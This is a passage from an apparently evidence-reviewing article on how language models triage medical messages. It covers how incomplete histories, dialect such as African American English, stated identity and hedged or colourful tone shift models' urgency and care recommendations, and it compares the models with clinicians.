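Auger and Scott (2026) tested urgency more directly in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*. They simulated conversations between a doctor and patients with 33 kinds of headache and facial pain, and varied how much of the history each transcript contained, from eight clinical features to the full 40. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini read the transcripts and chose between emergency care, review within 48 hours, routine follow-up and self-management. For dangerous conditions such as meningitis, the researchers classed the last two choices as unsafe.

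| Measure | Model | Full history | One-fifth of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe triage of emergencies | GPT-5.2 | 7.0% | 42.9% |
| Unsafe triage of emergencies | GPT-5-mini | 9.3% | 54.8% |
| Declined to decide on a scan or spinal tap | GPT-5.2 | 5.2% | 13.8% |
| Declined to decide on a scan or spinal tap | GPT-5-mini | 3.5% | 7.2% |

The triage question didn't let the models request more information or defer, so the results in the first two rows might be worse than they would be in a conversation. But the questions about scans and spinal taps allowed the answer "inappropriate to decide", and the models seldom chose it even when four-fifths of the history was missing.

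The percentages for emergencies are imprecise because they appear to come from only about 42 cases at each level of completeness. Auger and Scott also removed facts at random, but people probably leave out some kinds of fact more than others. No clinicians read the same transcripts, and some of the shortest may have looked harmless to anyone. Even so, the models became less likely to recommend seeing the patient as the history shrank, whereas a cautious reader would have become more likely to.

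### When the account arrives in stages

In *CARE-BENCH*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) examined whether models recognise when they need more information. They turned medical dialogues and consultations into 500 cases in which the patient tells their story in one to three stages. At each stage, the right response is either to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, a non-urgent appointment or urgent care. GPT-5.5 helped build the cases, and people reviewed those it flagged.

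Eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Llama 4 Scout, wrote free-form replies to 269 stages from 123 cases held back for testing, once with only the patient's words and once with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. GPT-5.5 then classified the action each reply conveyed. The table shows how often the models took the right action, averaged over all 11.

| Right action | Patient's words only | With the short instruction |
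|---|---|---|
| Ask for information | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Advise self-care or monitoring | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Recommend a non-urgent appointment | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Recommend urgent care | 72.9% | 75.8% |

Models were much better at recognising stated emergencies than incomplete accounts. When they should have asked for more information, their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment, which they did in 338 of 814 replies even with the instruction. That advice could leave the woman with the headache waiting days with a bleed.

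The scoring may understate how often the models asked questions. Each reply received a single label, so one that gave advice and ended with a question could count as advice. Hua and colleagues show such a reply from ChatGPT to someone who wrote only that they felt dizzy. The questions came after self-care tips and a long list of reasons to call an ambulance, so a dizzy person might not read that far. The researchers also capped the length of replies, which may have cut off some final questions.

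In another respect, the test is too easy. The patient discloses more whatever the model says, whereas a real person may stop writing after receiving advice.

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how models use facts that emerge later in a conversation. The chief complaint is the main reason a patient gives for coming, such as "chest pain". Six models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and two sizes each of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5) assigned ESI levels to 425 emergency cases, first from the hospital record and then from simulated conversations between nurse and patient. The researchers paused each conversation at five points. The first pause came after four turns, when the patient had already stated the complaint.

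The scores measured agreement with the recorded ESI level, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and large errors counted more heavily. With the full record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. With the conversations, every model scored lower at every point in the conversation, and reading to the end did not significantly improve scores over reading the first four turns. Fifty conversations written by clinicians gave the same result.

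The researchers then deleted or moved parts of the conversations. Deleting the first four turns changed the scores by up to 0.21, while deleting blocks of later turns made almost no difference. When the first four turns were moved to the end, scores returned to normal once the model had processed them. This suggests that including a fact in the main complaint matters more than putting it first, although shuffling all the turns also affected the scores.

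A model might therefore ask the right question and still make little use of the answer. The average probability that the four open models gave to the correct level fell during the conversation to between about a half and a sixth of its starting value. Srirag and colleagues conclude that models can extract the evidence but fail to integrate it. This conclusion partly combines results from different models, because Claude and GPT-5.5 extracted the warning signs, while the probabilities came from Gemma and Qwen.

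Three clinicians read 50 of the simulated conversations and chose when to commit to a level. They generally waited longer than the models and scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model, the larger Gemma, scored 0.295. The clinicians' scores are surprisingly high for triage, where experts often disagree, but the gap is too wide to attribute to the small sample.

### Whether models ask the right questions

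A chatbot can ask for missing facts, and the best models do so when the task explicitly gives them that option. *PSEBench* (2026), which concerns reports of patient-safety events rather than patients' own messages, includes 1,362 cases that lack a needed fact. The leading Claude and Gemini models and GPT-5.5 typically asked one question per case. DeepSeek-R1 and several others often asked none, and three specialised medical models almost never asked. Llama-3.1-8B asked at least four questions in most cases but recovered few of the missing facts, so the number of questions is a poor measure of their quality.

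Models ask questions less consistently in conversations with patients. The agents in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) reliably escalated obvious emergencies, but even GPT-5.5 and the Claude models sometimes questioned one patient thoroughly and acted too soon with the next. They were most likely to skip the clinical questions when the request sounded administrative, such as a prescription refill. Someone who has noticed a symptom but thinks it unimportant may well send such a request.

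Asking good questions and using the answers well also seem to be separate skills. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) tested them separately, using simulated patients who could disclose only what their hospital records supported, and found that models' performance on the two did not consistently match. Prompting a model to gather more history can even make its diagnoses worse. In *MediQ*, a 2024 benchmark cited by Sivanathan and colleagues, it lowered diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%.

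The strongest evidence in favour of asking users questions comes from Google's *SymptomAI* study, which ran in the Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One agent let the user lead, as consumer chatbots usually do, and the other four interviewed the user before suggesting diagnoses. The interviewing agents were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. An agent was counted as accurate if its five suggestions included the diagnosis that the user later reported from a clinician. Agents that followed a doctor's standard questions did about as well as agents that chose their own (77.5% and 72.1%, not a statistically significant difference).

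### Whether asking closes the gap

The *SymptomAI* result shows that interviews help people on average, but not that they help less fluent people more. The accuracy figures also leave out the people who said least. Users had to write at least ten words in total to be included, and the researchers used Gemini to remove conversations that contained too little for a medical assessment.

Follow-up questions can fail to draw out missing facts, as in one conversation that clinicians rated as poor. The user wrote only "Fatigue". The agent replied with four questions, about duration, pattern, severity and other symptoms, and the user answered "Headache". The agent then asked five questions about the headache. The user said only after these questions that the fatigue had lasted about a year. The conversation never produced enough information to support the thyroid disease diagnosis that the user reported.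 Short questions, asked one at a time, might have suited this person better.

Breda and colleagues also compared groups in a separate survey of 1,509 people. Diagnoses were somewhat more accurate for people with advanced degrees and slightly more accurate for those confident about finding health information online. Confidence in understanding medical information made no difference. Everyone answered the same preset questions, so the small differences are consistent with the idea that structured questions narrow the gap between groups. But the survey had no comparison group without the questions, participants rated their own literacy, and only 27 of them had not finished high school. None of these studies randomly assigned both fluent and less fluent people to be questioned or not and then compared the gap in urgency errors, which would be a proper test.

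### Delay and abandoned requests

There is even less evidence on the drawbacks of asking questions. About 40,000 people enrolled in the *SymptomAI* study and 13,917 completed a conversation, but Breda and colleagues do not say why the others didn't, so the questions may not have been the reason.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 of 114 patients completed an interview with AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, before an urgent-care visit. The other 14 reportedly did not because of technical problems, departures from the study protocol, or exclusion criteria that came up during the chat. The participants were a favourable group. Sivanathan and colleagues note that clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and that participants had to speak English and use a computer. Neither study measured how much asking questions delays care for someone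 in a queue.

The headache example gives a rough idea of the trade-off. A clinic could avoid missing bleeds by treating every vague headache message as an emergency, but it would then escalate 100 out of 100. If it instead asked how quickly the pain peaked, and all 100 people replied, only about four would answer "seconds". If 20 didn't reply, a nurse would need to telephone those 20, and the clinic would have about three urgent written replies to act on. The calls matter because the people who don't answer a written question may be the same ones who left out the decisive fact.

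## Dialect and the identity a model infers from it

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own vocabulary and grammar. People often use it to guess someone's region, class or ethnic group, and they can do so even when a message is clear and complete. Language models may do the same.

Most of the research compares African American English (AAE), which many Black Americans speak, with Standardized American English (SAE). AAE has consistent rules. For example, "he be working" means that he works regularly, while "he working" means that he is working now. A model that treats AAE as SAE with mistakes can therefore get the meaning wrong. A model may also interpret a sentence correctly but rate its writer less favorably because of the dialect.

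### Matched-guise probing

Since the 1960s, linguists have studied attitudes to dialects by playing people recordings in two dialects, often by the same speaker, and asking them to judge the speaker's character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted this method to language models. It has four steps:

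1. Take a text in AAE and a version in SAE with the same meaning. The researchers used 2,019 tweets and their translations.
2. Put each text into a prompt about the speaker, such as "A person who says [text] tends to be".
3. Record the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, such as "lazy" or "intelligent".
4. Compare the probabilities for the two versions.

The prompt never mentions race. For a prompt v and a word x, the association score is

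q(x; v) = (1/n) Σ log [ p(x | v(aᵢ)) / p(x | v(sᵢ)) ]

where n is the number of pairs, aᵢ and sᵢ are the AAE and SAE versions of text i, and p is the model's probability for the word after reading the prompt. A positive score means that the model associates the word more with AAE. If "lazy" has a probability of 3% after the AAE version and 2% after the SAE version, that pair contributes log 1.5, or about 0.41. A pair with equal probabilities contributes zero. The same method works for decisions, with a job or a verdict in place of the adjective.

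People who write in different dialects tend to write about different things, so the researchers ran a second comparison using AAE and SAE tweets with unrelated content. The results were similar, and the published averages combine both comparisons.

### Jobs, verdicts and hidden attitudes

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, all long since replaced: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models were less likely to associate almost every job with AAE speakers than with SAE speakers. The average score across 84 occupations was -0.046, meaning a job's probability was about 4.5% lower after an AAE text than after an SAE text. This difference is small, but it was larger for prestigious jobs. The occupations most strongly associated with SAE included professor, psychologist and economist, while those associated with AAE included cook, soldier and guard.

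In hypothetical trials, the models had to reach a verdict using only a single tweet by the defendant as evidence. They convicted AAE speakers in 68.7% of cases and SAE speakers in 62.1%. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they sentenced 27.7% of AAE speakers and 22.8% of SAE speakers to death rather than life imprisonment. The tweets had nothing to do with any crime, so they gave no reason to treat the two groups differently.

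The models' attitudes looked very different when the researchers asked about race directly. GPT-4 associated Black people most strongly with "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant", but AAE speakers with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Hofmann and colleagues call the first kind of attitude overt and the second covert. They compared both with surveys of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933, and found the covert attitudes less favourable than those in any of the surveys.

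Larger models had weaker overt stereotypes but stronger covert ones, even though they were better at predicting AAE text. Training with human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's answers, also improved only the overt attitudes. On a scale from -2 to 2, the favourability of overt associations rose from -0.2 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.0 in GPT-3.5. The favourability of covert associations was -1.1 in GPT-3 and -1.0 in GPT-3.5, and the difference was not significant. This comparison covers only two models, but it shows how a developer who tested for racism by asking about race could miss covert stereotypes.

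Hofmann and colleagues found that each of eight features of AAE, such as the "be" in "he be working", triggered the stereotypes when tested separately, and that texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly. They also tested whether a general bias against nonstandard spelling and grammar could explain the stereotypes, and found that it did not do so adequately.

### German dialects

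Prejudice against dialects extends beyond English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) paired 350 Wikipedia passages in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with translations into standard German. The study presented ten models with a dialect writer and a standard-German writer together. In one task, the model assigned each adjective in a list to one of the writers. In another, it wrote a short profile of each writer and then made a decision, such as which one should visit a careers stall for psychiatrists and which one should visit a stall for farmworkers.

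The researchers scored decisions from -1 (always against the stereotype) to 1 (always in line with it). GPT-5 Mini, the newest model they tested, scored 0.91 on decisions about education, so it followed the stereotype more than 95% of the time. The design probably contributed to such high scores, because the model had to send one writer to each stall and even a slight preference could decide the choice.

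Bui and colleagues also compared dialect with garbled text. They altered about half the words in the standard passages by adding, removing or replacing letters or whole words, then repeated the adjective task. For every trait except friendliness, the models showed more bias against the dialect than against the garbled text. This suggests that a model can pass a test that uses typing errors and still treat dialect speakers worse.

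Naming the dialect usually produced even more bias than using it. In the earlier American result, naming a group led to favourable answers, but Hofmann and colleagues had named a race, whereas Bui and colleagues named a dialect. Developers have worked hard to stop models from saying racist things and have probably paid much less attention to what models say about Bavarian speakers.

### A small replication with newer models

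Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, repeated the American experiment on a small scale with Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini. They used 15 pairs of sentences and eight questions about the writer. Claude Haiku chose janitor over software engineer for 14 of the 15 AAE writers and eight of the 15 SAE writers. When asked whether it would trust the writer with an important task, Llama said yes for 11 SAE writers but only seven AAE writers. All three models gave nearly the same answers for both groups when asked whether the writer was likely to get into trouble.

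The researchers then tried three ways to reduce the bias. They told the model to ignore dialect, asked it to reason step by step about whether its answer was biased, or had one agent answer, a second criticise the answer and a third revise it. Another language model rated the bias in each answer from 1 to 10. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for answers about AAE writers.

| Method | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 Mini |
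|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 2.03 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Instruction to ignore dialect | 0.67 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.68 | 1.95 | 0.30 |
| Three agents | 0.38 | 0.51 | -0.04 |

The three-agent method gave the smallest gap in every model. The single prompts were unreliable, and both widened Llama's gap. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama trusted 14 of the SAE writers and only two of the AAE writers. A smaller gap did not always mean better treatment. When told to ignore dialect, Claude Haiku did not trust 13 SAE and 14 AAE writers, up from 11 and 12.

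These results are tentative because the sample is tiny and the model that rated the answers may be biased. Some pairs also differ in meaning. One matches "I am exhausted after working all day" with "I be tired as hell after workin all day", but the second sentence contains a mild swear word and describes a regular state rather than a single day.

### When two people's words appear side by side

A triage system can score each request separately or compare requests with each other. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that this choice can affect the size of the bias. They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues and asked models to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The models saw either one tweet at a time or both versions together.

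When the models rated tweets separately, they favoured SAE on nearly every trait, mostly by small or moderate amounts. Showing the two versions together generally widened the gap. DeepSeek-V3's average effect size (the mean difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences) rose by 52%. The gaps grew on almost all traits for Llama-3.1-8B and on most traits for a small GPT-4 model. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions the same ratings. This reduced the gap for about half the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the results were less reliable when it rated both versions together.

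Other versions of Llama did not show this amplification consistently. The largest gaps in the separate ratings were for being articulate, incoherent or unsophisticated, which are close to judgments about the language itself. A triage model could rate a message as inarticulate without rating it as less urgent. Kondapally and colleagues caution that their ratings do not translate directly into decisions.

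Even so, the result matters for any system that ranks people by comparing them. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) had models compare emergency patients two at a time, and other researchers have ranked housing applicants in a similar way. A comparison normally has to produce a winner, so if two requests are equally urgent, their wording could determine which one ranks higher.

Suppose a clinic has 20 equally urgent requests, ten in AAE and ten in SAE, and a model compares every possible pair. Without bias, each request would win about half of its 19 comparisons. If the model picks the SAE request in 60% of the mixed pairs, SAE requests win 10.5 comparisons on average and AAE requests win 8.5. If it picks the SAE request in 90%, the averages are 13.5 and 5.5, and nearly all the SAE writers go to the front of the queue. A model that scored the same 20 requests separately on a five-level scale might put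 them all at the same level despite a slight preference for SAE, and the clinic could then see people in the order they wrote.

### How dialect could affect urgency

The dialect studies by Hofmann, Bui, Ullasci, Kondapally and their colleagues measured judgments about people, not urgency, so the claim that dialect would change someone's place in a triage queue is an inference. Dialect could have this effect in at least three ways.

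The simplest way dialect could affect priority is by causing a model to misunderstand the request. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, converted exam questions into African American English (AAE) and gave both versions to seven models, all now old. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science and from 82.1% to 74.5% in science and mathematics. A language model did the conversion, which may account for some of the loss. In a request for help, misreading a single verb could matter. "My chest be hurting" describes recurring pain and "my chest hurting" describes pain now, and a clinic might respond to them differently.

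Dialect could also affect credibility, but only if a model infers who is writing and then trusts that person less. There is some evidence for the inference. When Ullasci and colleagues asked Claude Haiku for possible names for the writer, it suggested names such as Deshawn and Jamal for AAE sentences, and Alex and Sarah for SAE ones. On trust, GPT-4's strongest covert association with AAE in the original study was "suspicious". The effect on triage could be large. In the earlier "worst pain ever" example, a model that took dialect as a sign of exaggeration would put a plain reporter's chance of serious illness at 14% instead of 77%.

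Clear symptoms in a patient's message could well reduce the influence of dialect, which is nearly all a model has to go on in a tweet about nothing in particular. But a study of clinical notes suggests that medical facts do not always prevent a model from responding sceptically to a patient. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. They added language that cast doubt on, blamed or belittled the patient, but left the vital signs and test results unchanged. In one neutral note, for example, a patient "still has 10/10 pain", while in the doubting version he "is insisting" on it.

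All nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tended to choose less intensive treatment when given the stigmatising notes. One stigmatising sentence was enough to change decisions, and more sentences had a greater effect. Asking the models to rewrite the notes in neutral language first did little to reduce the effect. The study tested treatment decisions rather than triage, and the doubt about the patient came from a clinician's words, not the patient's dialect. It therefore supports only the last part of the argument, that a model may recommend less care when it treats a patient as less credible.

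### From identity to diagnosis

The third possibility is that a model uses the writer's identity to choose a likely diagnosis and then bases the urgency on that diagnosis. The best evidence is from an experiment on gender. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same account of a two-week headache with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes, varying only the patient's stated age and gender. Each model answered 30 times for each kind of patient, and the table shows how often it recommended the emergency room.

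| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Gender not stated, 38 | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The gap at age 25 is very large for Claude and GPT, although all three models rated the symptoms about equally severe for men and women. Wong attributes the gap to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain with no known cause. The condition mostly affects women of childbearing age, and doctors often manage it outside the emergency room. Gemini diagnosed it in all 30 answers about 38-year-old women, but in only eight of the 30 about men the same age. Gemini never diagnosed it at age 65, when the gender gap also disappeared.

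The models were right that the condition is more common in young women. Wong objects that it can cause permanent sight loss, so the symptoms need urgent attention whether the cause is this condition or a tumour. On this view, gender can properly change the list of likely causes without changing how soon someone should see the patient.

However, the diagnosis does not fully explain the results. Claude mentioned the condition in every answer about 25-year-olds of either gender, but recommended the emergency room for nearly all the men and hardly any of the women. For the men, it usually also listed a possible tumour or other mass. The possible mass does not fully explain the difference either, because Gemini mentioned one in 26 of its 30 answers about 25-year-old women and never recommended the emergency room. The models also had to give a diagnosis before the urgency in every answer, which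 may have strengthened the link between the two. Asking some of the models for the urgency alone would have been a useful check.

The study covers one set of symptoms and has no reference label from clinicians. Many of the recommendations that women see a doctor also called for a prompt or urgent assessment, so the gap in care may be smaller than it appears in the table.

Wong did not test dialect. For dialect to have a similar effect, a model would have to infer the writer's identity from it and then associate that identity with a particular illness. Even then, it would be hard to predict whether the message's priority would rise or fall. In the United States, sickle cell disease mainly affects Black people, and it can cause attacks of severe pain. A model that inferred from AAE that a patient with severe pain was Black might treat the message as a possible sickle cell attack, and therefore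 as more urgent. It might also reproduce the unfounded suspicion, which Huang and colleagues describe among clinicians, that people with the disease are seeking drugs.

### Identity can raise or lower priority

Studies that state a patient's identity or history outright have found effects in both directions. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and varied details such as the patient's race, sexuality, income and housing while keeping the symptoms the same. According to UCSF's summary, *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the models were much more likely to recommend urgent care for patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, even when it was not clinically needed.

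Such patients might move up a queue, whereas the character judgments about AAE speakers would suggest the opposite, and American nurses under-triage Black patients more often than White ones. Moving up would not be simply an advantage, because the models also recommended more invasive procedures and mental health assessments for these groups, while they were more likely to offer advanced scans to patients described as having high incomes.

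Other labels lowered patients' priority. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study that used records from emergency departments in California and Massachusetts. The researchers paired patients whose conditions had seemed similarly severe at first, and asked three open models which of the two was more likely to deteriorate and should have priority. The records included the patients' outcomes, so the researchers could check the models' answers against those instead of a nurse's opinion.

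All three models performed well above chance with the basic clinical information. When the researchers added details that carry a stigma, the models more often gave low priority to patients who later became seriously ill. A history of frequent visits or psychiatric emergencies had some of the strongest effects. The announcement does not include the sizes of these effects.

Some of the study's comparisons changed the facts as well as the tone. "Opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" describes a patient in treatment, while "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" describes someone who has recently taken a drug that can stop a person's breathing. A model should be able to respond to that difference. The evidence of bias is stronger where the extra detail led the model to pass over the patient at greater risk.

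The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different models and set them different tasks. Omar and colleagues asked what care each patient should receive, so a model could recommend urgent care for everyone, whereas the UT Southwestern researchers made patients compete for priority. The labels may also have affected the models differently, since homelessness can make a patient seem vulnerable, while 17 visits in a year can make the latest one seem routine. A homeless patient who often visits the emergency department could prompt both responses, and neither study shows which would prevail.

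## Alarmed, hesitant and understated messages

Tone is harder to deal with than dialect because it sometimes carries information about need. Someone who writes that a pain is "really bad" may be in more pain than someone who calls it "a bit sore", or may just talk that way.

Nobody knows exactly how much tone should affect priority. The best available guide is how clinicians judge the same messages, and two experiments have compared clinicians' answers with models' answers.

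### Physicians and models read the same messages

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) is the larger of the two. Gourabathina and colleagues started with 1,954 medical cases and altered the patient's gender or tone, for a total of 6,232 scenarios. GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-R1-32B and MedGemma-27B, all now old, together produced 226,191 responses. Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience made 7,356 annotations covering about a third of the cases.

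Everyone answered three yes-or-no questions about home care, visits and resources such as tests, taken from the group's 2025 study, *The Medium is the Message*. Three physicians read each annotated scenario, and their majority answer on the original version was the reference label. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

GPT-4o changed the tone only of messages in a patient's voice, which were Reddit posts and questions from invented cancer patients. It was instructed to keep the changes slight. The colourful version added words such as "really", "very" and "quite", but no capitals and no "URGENT". The uncertain version added "I think", "maybe" or "a bit". In one altered message, a person whose arms ached after a sneeze wrote that their arms "really sometimes hurt".

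On the original cases, GPT-4o was about as accurate as the physicians, with 91.7% of its answers correct compared with 90.5% of theirs. Colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen's by 15.9. Physicians also changed their answers, but less. On the Reddit posts, their accuracy fell from 88.1% to 83.1% with colourful wording and to 85.2% with hedges. GPT-4o's fell from 89.9% to 79.8% with colourful wording and to 81.6% with hedges.

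Some of the physicians' loss is probably an artefact of the scoring. Each physician's own vote helped to set the reference labels for the original messages, which raised their scores there, but on the rewritten messages they had to match labels that other physicians had set. GPT-4o never had that advantage, so the difference between its loss and theirs may be larger than it looks.

An accuracy of 80% is also lower than the roughly 84% to 86% that a program would score across the whole benchmark by giving every patient the more common answer. That baseline may differ for the messages with altered tone.

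### Cases where the physicians did not change their minds

Adding "very" to a symptom may change its meaning, in which case a model would be right to change its answer. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same before and after the alteration. The table shows the change in accuracy on these cases, in percentage points. The first four columns of figures average over all four alterations (two of gender and two of tone), and the last two average the three decisions for each tone.

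| Reader | Home care | Visit | Resource | All decisions | Colourful tone | Uncertain tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4o | -2.2 | -6.0 | -2.6 | -3.6 | -5.4 | -5.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | -4.6 | -2.5 | -3.4 | -3.5 | -3.9 | -5.9 |
| MedGemma-27B | -3.7 | -0.2 | +0.1 | -1.3 | -0.3 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | -6.9 | -16.3 | -15.6 | -13.0 | -14.8 | -16.2 |
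| DeepSeek-R1-32B | -0.7 | -22.5 | -19.5 | -14.2 | -13.7 | -13.4 |

(The paper's summary prints DeepSeek's loss on visits as 12.5 points, but its detailed results and its own average both imply 22.5.)

The physicians' row is close to zero partly because the check removes every case in which their majority answer changed. With colourful tone, the majority answer on home care differed in 59 of 223 cases, although some of those differences must be ordinary disagreement between different trios of physicians.

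Excluding cases that physicians also read differently barely reduced Qwen's loss under colourful tone, from 15.9 points to 14.8. It roughly halved GPT-4o's loss, so about half of that loss came from cases where the rewrite had changed the meaning or the right answer was doubtful to begin with. MedGemma's results hardly changed, but that steadiness is worth little because the model was often wrong and had the lowest accuracy on the original cases.

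Even this check cannot prove that the two versions were equivalent, because a physician might find a case slightly more worrying after the rewrite and still give the same yes-or-no answer.

### Less care or more care?

The 2025 study reported that models recommended less care when messages were altered. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and altering the messages often made this worse. The difference needs explaining because both studies used the same three questions, along with Reddit posts and cancer patients' messages.

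If the 2025 study's figures are all shares of all cases, colourful language moved about as many home-care decisions towards more care as towards less, and uncertain language moved roughly twice as many towards more care as towards less. Only the decisions about visits shifted mainly towards less care.

The two studies also measure errors differently, and the same answers can support either conclusion. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients need a visit and 20 do not. After a change of tone, a model stops recommending a visit to four of the 80 and starts recommending one to two of the 20. As a share of all patients, 4% moved towards less care and 2% towards more, so the model seems less cautious than before. But if each error is measured as a share of the group in which it can occur, unnecessary visits rose by 10 percentage points (two in 20) and missed visits by only 5 (four in 80), so the model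 looks overcautious.

Reference labels explain less, because the 2025 study found its shift by comparing each model's answers with its answers to the original message, which requires no label. The 2026 claim that models recommend *too much* depends more on labels, since three physicians judged how much was enough.

The remaining possible explanations are the models and the rewrites. The two studies had no models in common, and the 2025 models wrote ordinary replies, while the 2026 models answered yes or no. The rewrites differed too. In 2025 the small model Llama-3-8B added exclamations such as "wow", whereas GPT-4o's later version of colourful tone was much milder. No published experiment has tested both groups of models on the same rewrites, so it is unknown how much each difference contributed.

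Two examples from *Sense and Sensitivity* show that hedging can lead models to recommend either more care or less. In the first, a person described stomach pain after a somewhat spicy lunch. None of the five models saw a need for tests at first, but all five recommended a test or another resource after a rewrite added a few words such as "might" and "possibly". Physicians saw no need for tests in either version. In the second, a cancer patient had found it painful and difficult to swallow for a week. The rewrite made this "some" difficulty and asked whether it was "likely" a side effect of treatment. Physicians wanted the patient seen and tested in both versions, but four of the five models dropped both recommendations after the rewrite.

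It seems that tone makes models' advice less reliable, and that the direction of the error depends on the model, the message and the decision. A clinic could not correct for this by moving every hesitant message up one priority level, because although that would help the cancer patient, it would send the person with the spicy lunch for more unnecessary tests.

### Changes that moved the clinicians instead

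The second comparison with clinicians found a kind of rewriting that affected people more than models. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, prepared 800 texts from 200 cases and gave them to GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med. The clinicians were 36 American medical students, and three of them read each text. Half of the cases had versions with altered gender or tone. For the other half, GPT-4 turned a written case description into a conversation between doctor and patient, and then into a summary of what the patient said.

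The students advised self-management far more often than the models, by about 37 percentage points. The models almost never advised it and almost always recommended a test or other resource. To compare how stable the answers were, the researchers calculated the mutual information between decisions on the original and altered texts:

I = Σ P(a, b) log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Here a is the decision on the original, b is the decision on the altered version, and the sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. A high value means knowing the first decision helps predict the second. Students scored higher than models on nearly every comparison of gender and tone. The researchers took this as evidence that models are more sensitive to both.

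Mutual information is a poor measure of stability for readers who nearly always give the same answer. Suppose a model recommends tests for 98 of 100 patients and never changes an answer after a rewrite. It would score only 0.14 bits, because its original decisions were so predictable. A group of students who say yes to half the patients and change one answer in five after a rewrite would score 0.28 bits, despite being less stable. *MedPerturb* therefore gives only weak support to the claim that tone affects models more than clinicians, and the physician comparison in *Sense and Sensitivity* is better evidence.

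The result for conversations and summaries uses a simpler measure, the share of decisions that changed. This share was about 20 percentage points higher for the students than for the models. After reading summaries, the students recommended self-management over 30% more often and resources about 20% less often than after reading the original descriptions. The models' average recommendations changed little.

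The researchers suggest that GPT-4's versions hid or left out relevant facts, or that models are better than people at reading text written by models. A third possibility is that models which recommend tests for nearly everyone had little room to change their answers. Whatever the reason, testing only the model would miss this effect. If a clinic has a model summarise messages for a nurse, the summary could lead the nurse to give a patient lower priority, even though the model would have given the same answer for the original message and the summary.

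### Recognising a style and allowing for it

People differ in how they usually report symptoms, and a good triage nurse makes some allowance for that. Samanta and colleagues tested whether models do the same in the triage task of *BayesBench*. They took 100 cases, spread evenly over four urgency levels (emergency, urgent, observation and routine), and split each into five to eight facts. A simulated patient then revealed the facts one message at a time in one of four styles:

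- An accurate patient describes the symptoms in neutral language.
- A hypochondriac exaggerates them and resists reassurance.
- A minimiser plays them down.
- A "cyberchondriac" has settled on a diagnosis found online, which may suggest the wrong urgency.

The correct urgency was the same in every style. The researchers tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. All are old and much weaker than current leading systems. After each message, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each style and each urgency level. They also asked for the urgency again after stating in the prompt which style the model had given the highest probability.

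By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models assigned a probability of about 0.80 to the correct style, compared with 0.25 for guessing. But their errors in judging urgency stayed roughly the same as more messages arrived. Stating the style in the prompt reduced these errors for several of the larger models, but not reliably. The models that recognised styles best were not consistently the best at judging urgency.

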